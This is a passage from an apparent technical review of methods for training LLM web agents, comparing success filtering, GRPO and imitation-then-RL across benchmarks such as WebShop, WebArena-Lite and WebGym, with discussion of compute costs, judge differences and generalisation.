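| WebVoyager | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 37.3% | – | 42.8% |
| WebVoyager | Qwen2.5 3B | 24.1% | 26.1% | – | 28.4% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 68.0% | 76.2% (GRPO) | 85.2% |
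| WebShop | Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6% | 60.0% | 80.8% (GRPO) | 84.6% |

The most direct comparison is on WebShop, where GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning with ordinary sampling, beat plain filtering by 8 and 21 points. GRPO made about 242,000 model calls while training the Qwen model, compared with 169,000 for filtering, so some of its advantage may come from more sampling. SCOPE, which uses better sampling followed by simple imitation, beat both with about 109,000 calls. Some of those calls went to DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than the agent, so the number of calls understates how much compute SCOPE used.

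The WebArena-Lite comparison is weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues used published results for WebRL instead of retraining it with the same data and budget. They also left out some websites and, judging by their percentages, tested on about 129 tasks instead of the usual 165. With so few tasks, the five-point gap between WebRL and filtering could easily be chance. In the same table, DigiRL scores 31.0%, ten points below filtering, although it beat filtering on Android. The reversal could be due to a difference in training set-up just as easily as to a weakness in DigiRL.

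Even the score of a finished model depends on who tests it. WebRL's original release reported 42.4% on WebArena-Lite for its 8-billion-parameter Llama agent, but Wang and colleagues measured 38.8% when they ran the same model in their own set-up. Their method, MiRA, rewards an agent for reaching intermediate goals. Its main result is 43.0% with a 12-billion-parameter model, on which WebRL scored 35.1%. With the same 8-billion-parameter model as the WebRL agent, MiRA scored 41.2%. MiRA's advantage in their tests is therefore about 8 points with the larger model and 2 with the smaller one.

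Different judges can make results impossible to compare. *RMSWeb* reports 57.7% on WebTailBench for its final 8-billion-parameter agent, while the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 scored 32.3% for reaching the correct final state. Liu and colleagues used a more general judge because the test's own verifier missed evidence that their agent had read in the page's text. To support this, they re-examined the attempts the original verifier had rejected and found that some rejections were wrong. They didn't re-examine the attempts it had passed, so their check could only reveal errors that lowered their agent's score.

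### Fresh data or failures?

Reinforcement learning usually combines fresh data with learning from failures, so a better score doesn't show which of the two helped. OpenWebRL's results are an example. Its teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted 15,601 tasks four times each. From the attempts that GPT-4.1 accepted, the researchers chose 412 trajectories covering 70 websites, keeping the shortest success for each task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these, then continued with GRPO:

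| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitating 412 successes | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After GRPO | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Teacher | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

After GRPO, the small agent beat its teacher on all three tests, which it had not done with imitation alone. But the GRPO stage collected about 54,000 new trajectories, and no version of the agent imitated only the successes among them, so the 16.4-point gain can't be attributed to learning from failures.

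*WebGym* provides part of the missing evidence. Its online method ignores failures, yet its agent gained nearly 17 points, so training only on newly collected successes can produce a large improvement. The researchers expected learning from failures to improve the result further, but left it out because training was more stable without it. A controlled test would collect the same trajectories on the same schedule and change only the weight given to failures.

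The initial imitation makes later reinforcement learning more productive. When Yang and colleagues applied GRPO to the model that had imitated the teacher, its success rate on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks rose by 22.3 points, compared with only 2.3 points when they started from the untrained model. The untrained model may have rarely succeeded on those tasks, which would explain the difference, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails.

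More imitation isn't always better. A model trained on 1,900 successes started well but finished below one trained on 412. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so its quality may have been the problem rather than its size. Xue and colleagues likewise found that heavy initial training made agents harder to improve later.

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) studied how to divide computing power between these stages. It trained an 8-billion-parameter student to imitate a 70-billion-parameter teacher's successes, then switched to reinforcement learning. Across 1,370 training configurations, the combination did better than either stage alone on MiniWoB++ and WorkArena. On MiniWoB++, it needed 55% of the computing power to match the best result from pure imitation. That makes a short imitation stage a sensible default, though both environments are easier to reset and check than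 live websites.

### When the simpler method is enough

Filtering has practical advantages that final scores don't measure. Researchers can collect trajectories for weeks, correct the judge, filter the same data again and retrain. Online reinforcement learning has to keep browsers running throughout training, and slow pages can leave expensive processors idle. *WebGym* cut the time needed to collect 1,800 trajectories on 64 CPUs from 264 minutes to 48.6 minutes by letting browsers run without waiting for one another.

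Filtering also works better with unreliable websites. If a shop blocks one attempt at the cereal errand, the filter discards that attempt and only the time it took is lost. GRPO may compare the blocked attempt with successful ones at the same errand and make its good clicks less likely. Yang and colleagues drop groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which removes tasks where the site blocked every attempt. A blocked attempt in a group with some successes can still have this effect.

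The advantage of filtering shrinks as the agent improves and its rare failures become more informative than its successes. UI-Voyager's results fit this pattern. When Lin and colleagues applied GRPO and PPO to the original model, they needed about 175 training steps to match the 64.0% achieved by one round of filtering, though that round also used the other Qwen models' trajectories. After three rounds of filtering, learning from failures added nearly eight points. For a new agent on slow live sites, the evidence supports starting with filtered successes and adding corrections from failures once further rounds bring little improvement.

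### Improvement on unfamiliar websites

Most of these gains were measured on tasks that resemble the training tasks. *WebGym* uses a stricter test of 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and removes every training task on those sites. The agent's score rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on these sites, where it had never practised, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged the attempts in both training and testing, so the agent may have learned some of its preferences as well as how to use websites.

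*WebGym*'s training set covers 127,645 websites. *WebGym* reports that performance improved as the variety, difficulty and number of tasks increased. OpenWebVoyager's agent, which practised on only 48 websites, improved little on unfamiliar ones. This difference is consistent with a benefit from variety, although the two projects used different models and amounts of data. About half of *WebGym*'s tasks come from the 20 most common sites, so they are less evenly spread than the number of sites suggests.

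Limiting the length of attempts also affects what the agent learns. *WebGym* limits the number of steps during training to save time and favour efficient successes. Yang and colleagues compared different limits in *OpenWebRL*. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent scored 60.7% when trained with a 10-step limit, 65.0% with 15 steps and 65.4% with 30. Training first with 15 steps and then with 30 gave 67.0%. A short limit reduces the compute needed for sampling, but the agent can't complete any task that needs more steps.

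An agent can also lose other abilities as it improves at computer tasks. EvoCUA's 32-billion-parameter agent rose to 56.7% on OSWorld, but it fell from 57.1% to 49.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, and from 78.1% to 68.1% on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images. Xue and colleagues mainly blame the general-purpose examples in the training data, which lacked the long reasoning that the original model had learned to produce. The 72-billion-parameter version, whose original training matched those examples better, largely kept its general abilities.
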